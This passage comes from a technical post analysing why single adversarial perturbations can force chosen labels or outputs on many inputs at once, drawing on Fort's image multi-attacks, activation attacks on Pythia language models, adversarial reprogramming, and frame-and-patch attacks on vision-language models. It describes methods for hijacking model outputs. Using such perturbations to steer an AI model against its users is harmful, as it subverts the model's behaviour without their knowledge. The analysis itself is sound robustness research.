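With 1,000 labels, fixing every other score relative to the target's takes 999 equations per image, so one vector with d = 150,528 entries can do this for 150 images. This is close to Fort's 160, but probably by coincidence, because the attacker only needs the target's score to be the highest. With two labels, this requires one inequality per image instead of one equation. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (Prüser, Kondor and Engel, 2021) explains that a vector with d entries can always satisfy d random inequalities of this kind, and can satisfy 2d with probability one half.

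With many labels, the attacker can use one equation per image and raise each target's score by the same large amount K. If all the gradients are random and equally long, v is about √n times as long as it would be for one image. Its component along any other gradient is about 1/√d of its length, so every other score changes by about K√(n/d), up or down. The largest increase among the 999 other scores is typically 3.2 times that size, so about half of the images reach their targets when n is around d/10, or 15,000. With n = 1,024, practically all should succeed.

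Fort's search fell well short of this. It may have stopped too early, or the real gradients may not be as linear and independent as the calculation assumes. Both assumptions are open to doubt:

- Linearity: *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents evidence that networks are almost linear at the scale of ordinary adversarial perturbations, but Fort's perturbations were larger. Fort also found two vectors that define a plane through one image on which the label "laptop" spells out "AGI" against a background of "daisy". Linear scores would give each label a single convex region, so separate letters would be impossible.
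- Independence: *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) notes that gradients in high dimensions are likely to be nearly perpendicular if they are independent and random. In trained networks, however, gradients at different images partly share directions. If they all lay in a subspace of dimension m, the limit would depend on m instead of d.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

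Varying the number of labels, C, would not help much to distinguish the linear count from log N / log C, because both are roughly proportional to 1/log C. The square of the largest of C normal values grows roughly as 2 log C, so the linear count gives n of about d/(2 log C).

A more direct test would be to compute the gradients once at the unaltered images, solve the linear equations for v, and see whether that vector works. If it does, we can explain the experiment without a vast collection of cells. Researchers could also measure how the length of the shortest successful vector grows with n. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, 160 images need a vector about √160, or 12.6, times as long as one image does. If one image needs a typical change of one grey level per value, 160 images need about 13 levels, or 13/255, which is above 8/255. The cell-counting model doesn't predict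 a length unless we also know how N grows with distance.

Another test would keep the resolution fixed and confine v to a random subspace. The linear count predicts that n is proportional to the subspace's dimension. Fort's resolution experiment seems to contradict that proportionality, because each doubling of the resolution quadrupled d but added only a roughly constant number of images. However, the experiment is not a clean test, because the number of steps was limited and the search could favour the easiest of 1,024 images.

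An earlier experiment offers a way to predict n from a separate measurement. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through image space and measured how many dimensions a slice needs before it contains an image that the network assigns to a chosen class with 50% probability. This number, q, is the effective codimension of the region of such images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, q was less than 72, in an image space of 3,072 dimensions.

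To control n images, v must lie in n such regions at once, each shifted by the position of its image. Codimensions add when randomly oriented regions intersect, so a suitable v should exist as long as nq is at most d. With q below 72, that allows at least 42 images. The evidence for this count is mixed. Averaging a small group of networks raised q roughly in proportion to the group's size, which agrees with Fort's finding that groups are harder to attack. Training on random labels also raised q, which should make multi-attacks harder, but Fort found that it made them easier.

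### The same task in language models

The best evidence that the limit grows with the number of dimensions comes from language models. These models turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called activations, and then predict the next token. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the activations of the first a tokens to make the model continue with t randomly chosen tokens. One perturbation had to work for up to eight texts at once, each with its own target. The longest continuation that succeeded half of the time followed the rule

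t = κfa/n,

where f is the share of activation values that the attacker could change, n is the number of texts and κ is a constant for each model. The total number of tokens controlled, nt, was therefore proportional to the number of values the attacker could change. For one model with 1.4 billion parameters, twelve combinations of a, f and n all fitted this rule.

| Model | Activation values per token | Output tokens controlled per input token | Values needed per output token |
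|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

The linear count comes close to these figures. The models choose between about 50,000 tokens, and the largest of 50,000 standard normal values is typically 4.2. Raising only the target scores should then take about 4.2², or 18, perturbed values per output token. If the attacker had to fix all 50,000 scores for each token, 2,048 perturbed values would not be enough to control even one token. The agreement may be partly luck, because the scores of different tokens are not independent and the perturbations had no size limit. But the cell-counting model does not predict any particular number.

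### When the targets depend on what the image shows

With random targets, the attacker has to control the label of every image separately. The task is easier if similar images have the same target. Elsayed and colleagues placed handwritten digits in the middle of a large picture and computed one surrounding pattern that made ImageNet networks give a different chosen label for each of the ten digits. On new digits, six trained networks gave the intended label 95% to 98% of the time. The cell-counting formula would imply about 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells for the 10,000 test digits of MNIST. But the attacker only had to match ten digits to ten labels, because the network could respond to features that all images of the same digit share.

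*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) proves that a shared vector can do something similar in a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The proof also relies on counting linear equations. If the layer has no more neurons than the input has values, one vector can shift the signal into every neuron by a chosen amount. The shifts are chosen to suppress neurons that hinder the new task and leave the helpful ones unchanged. The vector's length is about √d when the layer is much narrower than the input. The paper also proves that training on certain well-separated data can make this kind of attack fail, with accuracy on the new task falling towards 50%.

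In a direct follow-up to Fort's work, *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested separate targets on new photographs. They observe that multi-attacks work only on the images used to compute them, so they assigned one target to each category of image instead. They attacked models that answer questions about pictures, changing only a frame six pixels wide or small patches in the corners. With the frame, the success rate on new images for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 93% with two targets to 31% with nine. The corner patches contain 1,600 pixels, compared with 7,056 in the frame, and with eight targets their success rate fell to zero on two of the three models.

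Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of pixels, which fits the idea that each added constraint leaves the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from. But part of the decline comes from poor generalisation to new images. With the frame and five targets, Qwen2.5-VL gave the intended answer for 90% of the images used to compute the perturbation but only 66% of new ones. With two targets, the rates were 95% and 93%.
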